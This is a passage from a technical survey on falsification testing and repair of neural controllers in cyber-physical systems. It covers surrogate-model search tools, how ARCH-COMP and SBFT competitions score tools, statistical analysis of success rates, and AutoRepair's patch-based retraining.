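The paper reports this as 23.9% more violations, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. ARIsTEO succeeded in about 48% of runs and S-TaLiRo in about 24%. Most of the difference comes from the transmission. Menghi and colleagues also report that ARIsTEO needed 31.3% less time, but their averages of about 19 hours for ARIsTEO and 25 for S-TaLiRo give a reduction of 24%. These times, too, are estimates based on the satellite.

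The comparison probably makes ARIsTEO look somewhat better than it is, because Menghi and colleagues chose the type of surrogate by trying 35 configurations on the same five models. One result is also doubtful. On the health-care model, ARIsTEO's share of successful runs fell from 40% with 13 rounds to 13% with 15, even though two more rounds can't undo a success. With 100 runs each, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

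On the satellite itself, ARIsTEO found a violation of each of three requirements in a single round, which took about four hours. The requirements limited how far the satellite could point away from its target. S-TaLiRo found no violation of the two stricter requirements in the same time, but four hours is enough for only two or three simulations. These results show that ARIsTEO can work on an industrial model, but they give little evidence of how much better it is than an ordinary search.

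### Surrogates that a solver can search

ARIsTEO searches its surrogate by trial and error, as it would a simulator. If the surrogate's equations have a suitable form, a solver can calculate a promising input directly from them.

Koopman surrogates use linear equations, even for systems that are not linear. The trick is to add new variables, called observables, that are functions of the original ones. Suppose a system follows these rules:

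x(t+1) = 0.5x(t),  y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + x(t)²

The square makes the second rule nonlinear. But if z stands for x², then z(t+1) = 0.25z(t) and y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + z(t), so all the rules are linear. In practice, the rules are unknown, and an algorithm estimates the linear equations from recorded runs. FReaK, the competition tool that did best on the neural magnet and steam condenser benchmarks, uses this kind of surrogate. It looks for the run with the lowest robustness using a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables encode choices, such as which part of an "and" has the smaller margin. FReaK then checks the result in the full simulator.

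Many systems don't allow an exact conversion. If x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t)², the next value of x² depends on x³ and x⁴, whose next values depend on still higher powers, so the list of powers never ends. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) adds that linear approximations struggle with systems that have several resting points or repeating cycles. Its tool, FalConN, keeps the surrogate nonlinear and builds it in two steps.

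The tool starts by training a neural differential equation, in which a small network computes how fast the state is changing:

dx/dt = f_known(x, u, t) + f_θ(x, u, t)

Engineers can put the physics they know into f_known, so the network f_θ learns only the rest. A numerical solver turns the equation into a predicted run, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the recordings.

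Symbolic regression then replaces the network with an ordinary formula. An evolutionary algorithm combines additions, multiplications, sines and similar operations into candidate formulas, and the tool selects the one whose simulated runs best match the recordings. The formula loses some accuracy, but its derivatives are exact and take little computation.

With these derivatives, FalConN treats falsification as an optimal control problem. Normally, a solver for such problems looks for inputs that steer a system towards a goal, and here the goal is to violate the requirement. The solver needs a smooth score, so the tool replaces the minimum of the margins a₁, …, aₙ in the robustness rules with

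−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ))

and uses a similar formula for the maximum. Kötz and colleagues set k to 2. For margins of 3 and 1, the result is 0.99, which is very close to the true minimum of 1. For 180 equal margins, however, the result is 2.6 too low, so a safe run may look like a violation even if the surrogate is perfect. The tool therefore simulates every candidate in full and refits the surrogate if the candidate fails to violate the requirement.

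Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the three requirements for the magnet with a neural controller. They ran it ten times on each requirement, with at most ten full simulations per run. They took the other tools' results from the 2024 ARCH-COMP competition, in both its free and fixed input settings. The table gives the number of successful runs and, in brackets, the average number of simulations.

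| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK, free input | FReaK, fixed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (37.2) |
| NNβ | 10 (2.4) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (534.0) |
| NNx | 6 (4.8) | 10 (192.3) | 10 (165.3) |

FalConN could change its input at every time step of the optimisation, so the fair comparison is with the free setting. In that setting, FalConN needed far fewer simulations than FReaK on NNβ but slightly more on NN. On NNx, FalConN failed in four runs, though FReaK had a much larger budget. The success counts are conservative because Kötz and colleagues rejected counterexamples from solver runs that had not converged, even though these are real violations that an engineer would find useful.

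The evidence covers only one system, and the comparison counts simulations rather than time. In each round, FalConN retrains the network from scratch, searches for a formula and solves the control problem. If the benchmark is fast to simulate, these steps could easily take longer than the simulations they save.

### Replacing only the controller

Sometimes the neural network is the slow part. In a self-driving example from *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, running the controller took 78.8% of the search time and simulating the car only 14.2%. The paper's tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a short program and leaves the plant as it is. For the self-driving car, the program is a single line:

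δ = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272

Here δ is the steering command, η the angle between the car and the road, and d the distance from the centreline. Synthify finds the coefficients with an evolution strategy. It makes 50 randomly changed copies of the program, measures how far each copy's commands are from the network's, and shifts the coefficients towards the changes that brought the commands closer to the network's.

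Synthify then splits the requirement into parts. The car must keep its angle within 90 degrees and its distance within 2 metres on either side, which makes four parts. Before each search, the tool picks a part at random with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks the one with the lowest robustness so far. Simulated annealing looks for a violation of that part with the program in control. If it finds one, Synthify runs the same input with the original network, and adjusts the program if the violation was spurious.

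Picking the lowest robustness means comparing degrees with metres, so the scale problem returns, but only in a tenth of the choices. Most of the benefit seems to come from the random choices. In a tuning experiment on the eight systems described below, always choosing at random led to violations of about 81% of the parts on average, compared with 59% for always picking the lowest robustness.

The main experiment compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, on eight systems with DDPG controllers. Each tool ran ten rounds of 50 searches on each system. The experimenters had excluded seven other systems because earlier experiments had never found a violation in them. The table shows the success rates and, from a separate ten-minute test, the average time to find one violation.

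| System | PSY-TaLiRo, success rate | Synthify, success rate | PSY-TaLiRo, time | Synthify, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8% | 100% | 6.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Pendulum | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.1 s |
| Self-driving | 96.2% | 100% | 15.4 s | 5.5 s |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| Line of four cars | 42.0% | 100% | 129.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Line of eight cars | 0% | 100% | – | – |
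| Oscillator | 99.0% | 100% | 6.8 s | 1.3 s |

The paper reports its main results relative to PSY-TaLiRo's averages. Synthify's success rate was 100%, compared with 54.5% for PSY-TaLiRo, an increase of 83.5%, and almost all of the gain comes from four systems. Synthify found one violation 12.8 times as fast, but this figure leaves out the three systems in which PSY-TaLiRo found none, and it depends heavily on the line of four cars. On the other four systems it includes, Synthify was about three times as fast. Synthify also violated an average of 83.9% of the parts of the requirements, compared with 35.3% for PSY-TaLiRo, an increase of 137.7%.

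A faster controller explains the shorter times but not the higher success rate, since both tools had the same number of searches. When the experimenters searched with the original network instead of the linear program, Synthify's success rate fell from 100% to 51.7%. The program may make robustness vary more smoothly with the input, so that the search gets stuck less often. It may also control the system worse than the network, which would make violations easier to find. A worse controller would normally produce many spurious counterexamples, but there were only 2.1 per 50 searches on average.

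The paper attributes this low number to how closely the programs imitate the networks, but the programs' commands differed from the networks' by 19% of the output range on average, which is not very close. The oscillator had the largest difference (40%) but no spurious counterexamples, while the self-driving car had the smallest (7%) but 3.5 spurious counterexamples. A program that imitates its network poorly can evidently still lead the search to real violations, at least in systems that are easy to break.

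Even a perfect program can save only the time spent on the controller. Replacing the network makes the search at most 4.7 times as fast if the network takes 78.8% of the time, and at most 1.1 times as fast if it takes 10%. In the satellite model, where the physics is slow to simulate, this approach would save very little time.

### Replacing only the physics

The opposite approach is to keep the control software and learn a model of the plant. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) does this for conventional control programs, which choose between several branches of code at every step. A program with three branches can follow about 3.5 billion sequences of branches over 20 steps, far too many to simulate one by one.

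RampoNN groups these sequences and calculates limits on the robustness of each whole group. If even the lower limit is positive, every run in the group is safe, so the tool discards the group without simulating any of it. An ordinary search then concentrates on the remaining groups. The limits have to be narrow, because a wide range such as −50 to 60 rules nothing out. The tool therefore uses networks built from Bernstein polynomials, because their outputs are easier to bound than those of ordinary networks.

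The calculation adds a margin for the plant model's error at each step. If the model predicts a water level of 5 metres and the error is at most 0.1 metres, the calculation includes all levels from 4.9 to 5.1 metres. But Tsujio and colleagues assume the maximum error is given. An engineer who uses the largest error in a set of recordings can't be sure that the error is never larger elsewhere. If it is, the tool may discard a group that contains a violation, and no later simulation will reveal the mistake.

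In tests on a water tank and a car engine, neither of which had a neural controller, RampoNN sped up the search by up to 98.27%. A neural controller has no small set of branches to group, so the method would need another way to divide up the controller's behaviour.

### Replacing perception

Searching for failures in a car that detects obstacles with a camera is hard because the input to its network is an image with thousands of pixels. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) proposed searching the car and its image classifier separately, then combining the results.

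Their method temporarily replaces the classifier with two trivial ones, one that is always right and one that is always wrong, and uses a standard falsification tool to test the car with each. Misclassification doesn't explain a crash that happens even with the always-right classifier, and it doesn't matter in situations where the car stays safe even with the always-wrong one. The method therefore looks for misclassified images from the remaining situations, where the car is safe with the first classifier but crashes with the second.

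For example, a car that drives at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle comes into view at 60 metres, the car has 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, to detect it. At ten images per second, the car travels 2 metres between images, so one missed detection is harmless, but 18 in a row cause a crash.

To find such mistakes, the method varies a few features of the scene, such as the brightness and the position of the obstacle, and generates an image for each combination. The search then covers a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels. A misclassified image may not cause a violation, so the tool still has to run the whole system with the classifier's actual mistakes to check.

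The two trivial classifiers may not cover every failure. A classifier that alternates between detecting and missing an obstacle could make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly, which might be more dangerous than a classifier that is consistently wrong. The generated images may also look unlike anything a real camera would record.

### Describing all the failures and removing invalid ones

Any search method can find failures that depend on unrealistic inputs, because the search itself doesn't check whether an input could occur in practice. If the lead car in an ACC test can brake at 30 metres per second squared, the search will use this to cause a crash, although no ordinary car can brake that hard. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues also call such failures spurious in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023), but the cause here is an invalid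 input rather than an inaccurate surrogate. Replaying the input on the full simulator doesn't help, because it produces the same failure.

A failure model is a set of rules describing which inputs cause failures. In one example, an autopilot must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. A random search found several failures, and the failure model summarised some of them in the rule that the autopilot fails if the pilot points the nose steeply downwards and gives almost no throttle for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook confirmed that climbing requires enough throttle and a nose that isn't pointing down. The tests therefore revealed a missing condition in the requirement rather than a fault in the autopilot.

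Learning rules requires many examples of passing and failing inputs, and a surrogate helps to produce them. Jodat and colleagues train seven types of model to predict a test's score, which is negative if the test fails, and use whichever model currently has the lowest average error. Suppose this error is 2. If the predicted score is 8, the true score probably lies between 6 and 10, so their method labels the test as passed without simulating it. If the prediction is −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both failing and passing scores, so the method runs the simulator and retrains the models with the result.

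This check lets some wrong labels through, because individual errors are often larger than the average error. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, a test whose prediction is exactly 2 above zero has about a 21% chance of failing. No later step corrects the wrong labels.

The resulting failure models predicted the outcome correctly for 83% of tests on average. They identified 88% of the failures (recall), but only 72% of the tests they labelled as failures failed (precision). This is accurate enough to suggest where to look for failures, but an engineer shouldn't exclude a whole region of inputs based on such a rule alone.

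Someone who knows the system also has to decide whether the inputs a rule describes are invalid, because the rule itself doesn't show this. For example, "The ACC fails if the lead car brakes at more than 8 metres per second squared" describes a real hazard rather than a limit on reasonable tests, since drivers do brake that hard in emergencies. Jodat and colleagues point out that even invalid inputs may call for a safeguard, because a faulty sensor or a pilot's mistake can produce them.

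Some simulators give different results for the same test. Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, calls this flakiness and develops rules that remain stable despite it. One replay on a flaky simulator may not be enough to show whether a candidate is spurious.

### When a surrogate is worth building

Whether a surrogate is worth building depends mostly on how long the simulator takes to run. A surrogate clearly makes sense for the satellite, but much less for an ACC model that runs in 1.5 seconds. Before building one, an engineer can measure how much of the run time the controller and the plant each take, since replacing the faster part saves little time.

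The number of inputs affects some surrogates more than others. The satellite has four input signals with 16 control points each, or 64 numbers in total. A model that predicts robustness directly from these numbers gets only one example per simulation, so it would need many simulations. A model of how the system changes over time learns from every time step, so ARIsTEO could start from a single run. Images are difficult for both kinds of model. Synthify's program would need 10,000 coefficients per command for a picture of 100 by 100 grey pixels, and the paper names such inputs as its main limitation.

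Smooth behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a surrogate model to help the search, although it is easier to learn than sudden switching. Kötz and colleagues chose the magnet partly because it doesn't switch between modes, and they leave systems that do to future work. But ARIsTEO had its largest advantage on the automatic transmission, which changes gear, probably because even a crude model captures that more throttle leads to more speed. In the free setting of the 2024 competition, it did worse than random sampling on the magnet's NN requirement, succeeding in only five of ten runs, with an average of 133 simulations.

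An engineer can't easily predict which of these cases applies, but can watch the replays. If candidates keep turning out to be spurious even after refitting, the surrogate is wasting simulations that an ordinary search could use.

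## How are falsification methods scored, and what do the scores leave out?

Most studies score a falsification method by its success rate and by the average number of simulations or seconds its successful runs took. Some also count how many failures it finds in a fixed time, and a few measure how much those failures differ.

The average number of simulations can hide a lot of variation between runs. In the 2026 edition of the ARCH-COMP competition, ARIsTEO broke a requirement for the levitating magnet in all ten runs, with a mean of 141.5 simulations but a median of 9. About half of the runs therefore needed nine simulations or fewer, while a few took hundreds. A larger problem is that averages usually cover only the successful runs, so a method that fails often may still look fast.

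### The ARCH competition

In 2026, there were 30 requirements for 12 models, including a line of five cars, an F-16 that must not hit the ground, and five synthetic models. The participants ran their tools ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. Khandait and colleagues list the number of successful runs and the mean and median number of simulations, but not running times, which would have been hard to compare because the teams used different computers and versions of MATLAB.

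Eight tools took part, including ForeSee, ARIsTEO and PSY-TaLiRo. ATheNA combines the robustness with a score written by an engineer. FalCAuN learns a finite-state model of the system, and FlexiFal fits a decision tree that predicts robustness from the input. The other two tools, CRLFal and GLLMPro, were new. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the input step by step, rewarding behaviour that contributes to a violation. GLLMPro prompts GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time, based on the requirement, the signal names and the earlier results.

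The table shows the number of successful runs and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs. The organisers fixed the control points in advance. A dash means no result.

| Requirement | Random sampling | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed below 120 (AT1) | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1.0) |
| Transmission: no quick shift out of fourth gear (AT54) | 10 (47.9) | 10 (119.0) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (161.0) |
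| Five cars: rule linking two of the gaps (CC5) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (91.9) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52.2) | 7 (250.9) |
| Five cars: all gaps above 7.5 (CCx) | 6 (396.7) | 3 (46.7) | 10 (39.8) | 10 (102.3) | – |
| Magnet with a neural controller (NN) | 10 (277.2) | 10 (52.9) | – | 10 (126.6) | 10 (158.2) |

Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, and the results in the table justify that decision. GLLMPro found a violation of the speed limit with its first input in every run, while random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations. On AT54 and CC5, however, GLLMPro did worse than random sampling. CRLFal did very well with a budget of just 100 simulations, but its team submitted results only for the transmission and the line of cars, neither of which has a neural controller.

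GLLMPro's results were more convincing on a version of the magnet requirement that permits a larger error. It succeeded in all ten runs, compared with five for ForeSee. GLLMPro needed a median of 160 simulations, so at least half of its runs would have failed with the budget of 100 that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave their own language-model tool.

Many of the requirements are too easy for success rates to distinguish the tools. With fixed control points, random sampling falsified 15 of 29 requirements in all ten runs. A good result may also depend on where a tool starts. In the power mode of the fuel control, ForeSee found a counterexample with its first simulation in every run, probably because its default starting input happens to be one. Random sampling never found a counterexample there.

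### What changed from 2025

The benchmarks stayed the same from 2025 to 2026, but FReaK did not take part in 2026. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that FReaK falsified the requirement for the steam condenser's neural controller in all ten runs in the setting with free control points. No tool falsified it in 2026. Someone who saw only the 2026 results might think the controller was safe, although a counterexample was already known.

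ARIsTEO's results changed between the 2025 and 2026 reports, even though both describe the same settings. The transmission requirement AT6c limits the speed to 65 in the first 20 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. With free control points, ARIsTEO found a violation in all ten runs in 2025 and in none in 2026. This is very unlikely to be chance, so something else must have differed, such as the software version or how the team recorded its results. PSY-TaLiRo's team submitted no new results, so the organisers reused its 2025 results.

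*ARCH-COMP25 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Ladner, 2025) describes an automated system that runs submitted tools on the same hardware, with all the software they need. The organisers plan to extend it to every category of the competition, which would make running times comparable and might help explain changes like ARIsTEO's.

### Checking the counterexamples

For each submitted input, the organiser uses a separate program to check three things:

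- whether the input stays within the permitted range
- whether it really breaks the requirement
- whether the reported robustness agrees with the claimed result

The check caught mistakes in some of FalCAuN's counterexamples. FalCAuN samples the signals only at certain moments, so it may report that an event never occurred when it occurred between samples.

But a counterexample that fails the check isn't always wrong. One fuel control requirement limits the pedal angle to below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs obeyed this limit, but some were so close to it that the results file rounded them to exactly 61.2, and the checking program rejected them. For the magnet, the program rejected several counterexamples that the organisers then confirmed by hand in 2025. They didn't find the cause, because the program's developer had left the competition. The same disagreement appears in the 2026 report,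 so the check is least reliable on the magnet, one of the few benchmarks with a neural controller.

The two reports also differ on which models the program can check. Khandait and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had extended it to the five synthetic models, but Khandait and colleagues (2026) list these models as unsupported.

### Work that the simulation count leaves out

ATheNA's results depend on expert knowledge that its simulation counts don't include. Its team studied each model to write a suitable score. For one gear requirement (AT51), the score doesn't use robustness and favours inputs whose first three throttle values are close to 35%, 0% and 50%. This gives the search a strong hint about which inputs violate the requirement, and an engineer with a new system would first have to work out such a hint.

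FlexiFal chose the amount of training data by trial and error, seeking the smallest amount that still led to a counterexample. The score excludes the attempts this took. GLLMPro discards duplicate and invalid inputs before simulating them, so its count excludes the language model's time and cost for generating them. These choices follow the rules, but they make a low simulation count a poor guide to total effort.

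### The cost of one counterexample

One way to include failed runs is to ask how many simulations an engineer would need, on average, if they restarted the search until it succeeded. For a method with success rate p, there are on average (1 − p)/p failed runs before each success. If a failed run uses the full budget of B simulations and a successful run uses s on average, the cost of one counterexample is

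s + B × (1 − p)/p

Xie and colleagues don't state the simulation budget for their Mosaic experiments. The table below uses their results for ACC-SAC with the strict safe-gap requirement and an assumed budget of 300 simulations.

| Method | Successes out of 30 | Simulations per successful run | Simulations per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6 | 71.7 | 1,272 |
| Breach | 9 | 51.7 | 752 |
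| Mosaic without the model | 15 | 67.8 | 368 |
| Mosaic | 15 | 64.6 | 365 |

Breach has the lowest average over its successful runs, but it needs about twice as many simulations per counterexample as Mosaic. The averages in the original results therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order.

The calculation still leaves out the 20,000 simulations that Mosaic needs to build its abstract model. Compared with Breach, Mosaic saves about 387 simulations per counterexample, so it has to find about 52 counterexamples before it has made up for the preparation. With a budget of 1,000 simulations per failed run, the number falls to about 15. Compared with the variant without the model, Mosaic saves only about three simulations per counterexample, and it would take more than 6,000 counterexamples to repay the preparation. (The variant's average is one of the figures that appear twice in the preprint,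 so this last number is doubtful.)

Much of this preparation may also be unnecessary for an engineer who wants only one counterexample. If Xie and colleagues generated the inputs for the 20,000 recordings the same way as for random sampling, about 16 of the recordings should already violate the requirement, so the engineer would have a counterexample before the guided search began.

Breach is faster than Mosaic even when preparation time is excluded. Its successful runs took about 1.3 seconds per simulation, compared with about 3.8 for Mosaic's. If failed runs take the same time per simulation as successful ones, finding a counterexample takes about 16 minutes with Breach and 23 with Mosaic. Mosaic would be faster if each simulation in Breach took more than about 2.4 seconds and Mosaic's extra time per simulation stayed the same.

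Failed runs have an even larger effect on the CCx results in the ARCH competition. ATheNA averaged 46.7 simulations and ForeSee 102.3, but ATheNA's average excludes the seven of its ten runs that failed. Counting 1,500 simulations for each failed run, ATheNA needs about 3,550 simulations per counterexample, compared with 1,400 for random sampling and 102 for ForeSee.

PSY-TaLiRo's figures in the competition seem to include failed runs, although the report says the averages cover only successes. On one requirement for the line of cars (CC4), the tool succeeded once but has a mean of 1,387.3 simulations and a median of 1,500. With a single success, the two should be equal. If each of the nine failed runs counts as 1,500 simulations, the successful one took 373. PSY-TaLiRo's averages therefore can't be compared directly with those of the other tools.

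### How much could be chance?

A success rate from 30 runs is only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 33% to 67% for 15 successes and 17% to 48% for nine. If we use the ends of these intervals in the calculation above, finding one counterexample takes between 380 and 1,550 simulations with Breach and between 210 and 670 with Mosaic.

These ranges overlap, so ACC-SAC alone doesn't show that Mosaic is better. If both methods had a true success rate of 40%, a gap of at least six successes would occur in about one in seven such experiments.

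On ACC-DNN₂, Mosaic succeeded in 20 runs and the variant without the model in 19. The confidence intervals for their success rates are about 49% to 81% and 46% to 78%, so we can't tell from one extra success which method is better. An experimenter would need about 350 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%.

The ARCH competition uses ten runs, which leaves even more uncertainty. A tool that succeeds in all ten has a 95% interval for its success rate of 72% to 100%, so it could still fail in a quarter of future runs.

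Combining results from several problems makes it easier to tell a real difference between methods from chance. Over the six problems in the Mosaic experiment that have no repeated figures, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about nine successes. Mosaic's lead of 56 over Breach is therefore strong evidence that it does better on these problems, but its lead of nine over the variant without the model could easily be due to chance.

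### Rank tests and effect sizes

To compare how many simulations two methods need, software-testing researchers often use the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the results instead of their averages. They combine it with the Vargha–Delaney effect size, which estimates how likely a run of one method is to beat a run of the other.

Suppose method A needs 20, 35 and 50 simulations in three runs, and method B needs 40, 60 and 90. A is faster in eight of the nine possible pairings of a run of A with a run of B, so the effect size is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to be faster, and by convention 0.71 or more is a large effect.

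The test calculates how often chance would produce an order at least this uneven. There are 20 ways to divide six different results into two groups of three. Four of them are at least this uneven, two favouring A and two favouring B, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.2. The effect is large, but three runs per method are too few to rule out chance. With thousands of runs, a difference too small to matter can have a very low p-value.

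Ranks also make it easy to include failed runs. If both methods have the same budget, a failed run counts as slower than every successful one, and two failed runs count as a tie. Xie and colleagues published only counts and averages for ACC-SAC, so the full comparison isn't possible. If we compare only whether each run succeeded, the effect size for Mosaic against Breach is 0.60, which is usually considered small.

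### Scoring self-driving tests

The SBFT competition for self-driving cars has changed its task and its scores several times. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues (2026) gave the tools sets of simulated drives from a collection of 32,580 and asked them to order the drives so that those most likely to fail came first, rather than search for failures. The simulations had already taken place, so the organisers knew which drives failed. Such an ordering helps engineers who have changed the car's software and want to repeat the most informative tests first.

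The main score is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TFₘ)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number that fail, and TFᵢ is the position of the i-th failing test. If two of ten tests fail, in positions 1 and 4, the score is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. If they are in positions 7 and 10 instead, the score is 0.20. A random order scores 0.50 on average.

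A second version weights each test by its simulation time, so finding a failure after several short tests scores higher than finding it after several long ones. The published formula probably contains a mistake, because its last term is 1/(2m) instead of 1/(2n). For ten equally long tests with the two failing tests run first, the published formula gives 1.10, while the ordinary APFD is 0.90. The organisers also measured the simulation time to the first failure and to the last.

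Only one tool, ITEP4SDC, entered. It predicts how likely a test is to fail from the length, angles and curvature of the road (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026, *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*). Its average APFD was 0.79, compared with 0.50 for a random order, and it reached the first failure after 55 seconds of simulation instead of 146.

These averages leave out most of the tool's attempts. ITEP4SDC failed to produce an order for 35,659 sets of tests and succeeded for only 5,941, or 14%. If an engineer used a random order whenever the tool failed, the average APFD would be about 0.54. Aryan and colleagues report the failures but don't know their cause. If the tool succeeded mostly on small sets, that would also partly explain its shorter times.

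### Counting different failures

In earlier editions of the competition, the tools had to produce new failures. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023), six tools had three hours per run to design roads on which a simulated car would leave its lane. The organisers scored diversity rather than the number of failures, because a simple count would reward a tool that found one difficult bend and kept changing it slightly.

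They described each failure by four features, measured from 30 metres before the failure to 30 metres after it: the number of directions the road covers, its sharpest curvature, the variation in the steering angle and the car's average position in the lane. Dividing each feature's range into ten intervals makes a map with 10,000 cells. A tool's score for a run was the number of cells in which it found a failure, divided by the number in which any tool found one in any run.

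Forty failures in the same cell therefore count once, while five failures in five cells count five times. The score depends on the features and the width of the intervals. Two failures with different causes can share a cell, and two nearly identical ones can fall in different cells. The score also depends on the competitors. If a tool covers 8 of 100 cells and a new competitor adds another 100 cells to the total, the first tool's score falls from 0.08 to 0.04 with the same results.

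CRAG, which builds roads from systematic combinations of lengths and curvatures, won with a total score of 0.222, ahead of RIGAA with 0.151. It also found the most failures, averaging 43.3 for a conventional driving program and 6.0 for DAVE-2, a neural controller that steers by camera. In this case, the same tool won on both diversity and number of failures.

The published scores for the two cars seem to have been swapped. WOGAN found 22.8 failures for the conventional program and 0.4 for DAVE-2, but its diversity scores are 0.006 for the conventional program and 0.064 for DAVE-2. A swap would not affect the totals, but the explanation that WOGAN came third mainly because of its results on DAVE-2 is probably wrong.

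The failure counts don't show that the neural controller was safer, either. DAVE-2 drove at up to 25 kilometres per hour and failed if more than 10% of the car was outside the lane. The conventional program drove at up to 70 kilometres per hour and failed only if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane.

The organisers' page *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition* still lists a diversity measure for a later task, in which tools select tests from a collection. The 2026 edition has no such measure, so a tool could score well by putting many similar failures first and a different, more serious one near the end.

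### Do the benchmarks resemble real controllers?

Many of the neural controllers in these experiments are tiny. The supervised ACC networks that Xie and colleagues tested have three layers of 50 neurons or four layers of 30, and their fuel control networks have three layers of 15 or four of 10. With three inputs and one output, the three-layer ACC network has about 5,400 parameters. The smallest fuel control network has about 390 if it uses the four measurements listed earlier. By comparison, connecting a 100-by-100 greyscale image to a single layer of 50 neurons would take 500,000 weights.

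Network size affects some methods more than others. A search that uses only the input and the robustness works the same way on large and small networks, although each simulation of a large one may take longer. Methods that measure neuron coverage or imitate the controller with a short program depend much more on the controller's size and inputs. Good results on a network that takes three measurements as input are therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a controller that uses a camera.

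Another limitation is that only four of the 30 requirements in the ARCH benchmarks concern a system with a neural controller, three for the magnet and one for the steam condenser. The five synthetic models are recurrent neural networks, but they represent whole systems rather than controllers, and their developers trained them on artificial signals chosen to fit a formula. They are useful as difficult search problems, and no tool falsified the requirement for the second one (SB2) in either year. However, they don't correspond to any physical machine, so success on them doesn't show that a tool can find realistic failures.

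The choice of systems can also favour the methods under test. Synthify's evaluation leaves out systems with no known violations. This makes sense for comparing search speed, because a search can't succeed if there is nothing to find, but it also excludes systems whose violations were too rare for earlier methods to find, where a better search would be most useful.

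## How is an unsafe neural controller repaired?

A counterexample proves that a controller is unsafe, but it doesn't show which command was wrong. If the gap to the lead car becomes too small 31 seconds into a drive, the network has already issued about 310 commands. It may have started braking a second too late or driven too fast for the ten seconds before that. A person can't supply the right command the way they could supply the right label for a misclassified image, because whether an acceleration is right depends on the commands that follow it.

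Changing the last command before the violation often doesn't help. Suppose a car is closing in on the one ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Under full braking, it closes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres of the gap before it matches the other car's speed. If the gap is only 9 metres, the cars haven't collided yet, but every available command leads to a collision, so a useful repair has to change an earlier command.

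The change can also cause new failures, which engineers call regressions. Most weights in a network influence commands in many situations, so changing a weight to prevent one collision may cause another in a drive that used to be safe.

### Repairing the drive first, then the network

AutoRepair, the tool by Lyu and colleagues, doesn't try to identify the wrong command. It looks for a change to the commands that would have prevented the violation, and then trains the network on the corrected drive:

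1. Simulate the system with random inputs and pick out the runs that violate the requirement.
2. In each of these runs, find the moments when the violation starts and ends.
3. Search for a patch, a stretch of new commands that replaces part of the old ones. It must start no later than the violation starts and end no later than the violation ends.
4. Simulate the drive again. The network controls the car until the patch starts and again after it ends. If another violation occurs, go back to step 2.
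5. Retrain the network with the states and commands of the repaired runs.

A patch consists of a start time, an end time and four command values joined by straight lines. For example, if the gap is too small from second 31 to second 34 of a drive, a patch might run from second 27 to second 32 and make the car brake earlier than the network did.

The search has conflicting goals. Harder braking increases the robustness, but it also moves the commands further from the original ones, which could make the car slower or less comfortable and put extreme commands into the training data. AutoRepair therefore uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals. It works with 40 candidate patches over 10 generations, so it tries about 400 patches per search. The result is a Pareto front, a set of patches in which none is better than another on every goal. A selection rule then picks one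 patch from those that satisfy the requirement:

- MinSat picks the patch with the smallest safety margin.
- Similar picks the patch closest to the original commands.
- Random picks any of them.

Repairing one run took between 172 and 632 seconds on average, depending on the system. For the less safe of the two cruise controllers, repairing all 1,800 unsafe runs took 1.01 million seconds of computing time, or almost 12 days. The runs don't depend on each other, so an engineer can spread them over many machines.

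### The results depend on the selection rule

Lyu and colleagues tested AutoRepair on six neural controllers, two each for cruise control (ACC), fuel control (AFC) and the water tank (WT). They used 10,000 random runs to repair each controller and another 1,000 to test it. The table shows the safety rates in the test runs.

| Controller | Before repair | MinSat | Similar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
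| ACC#1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| ACC#2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| AFC#1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| AFC#2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| WT#1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| WT#2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Average | 89.0% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 91.7% |

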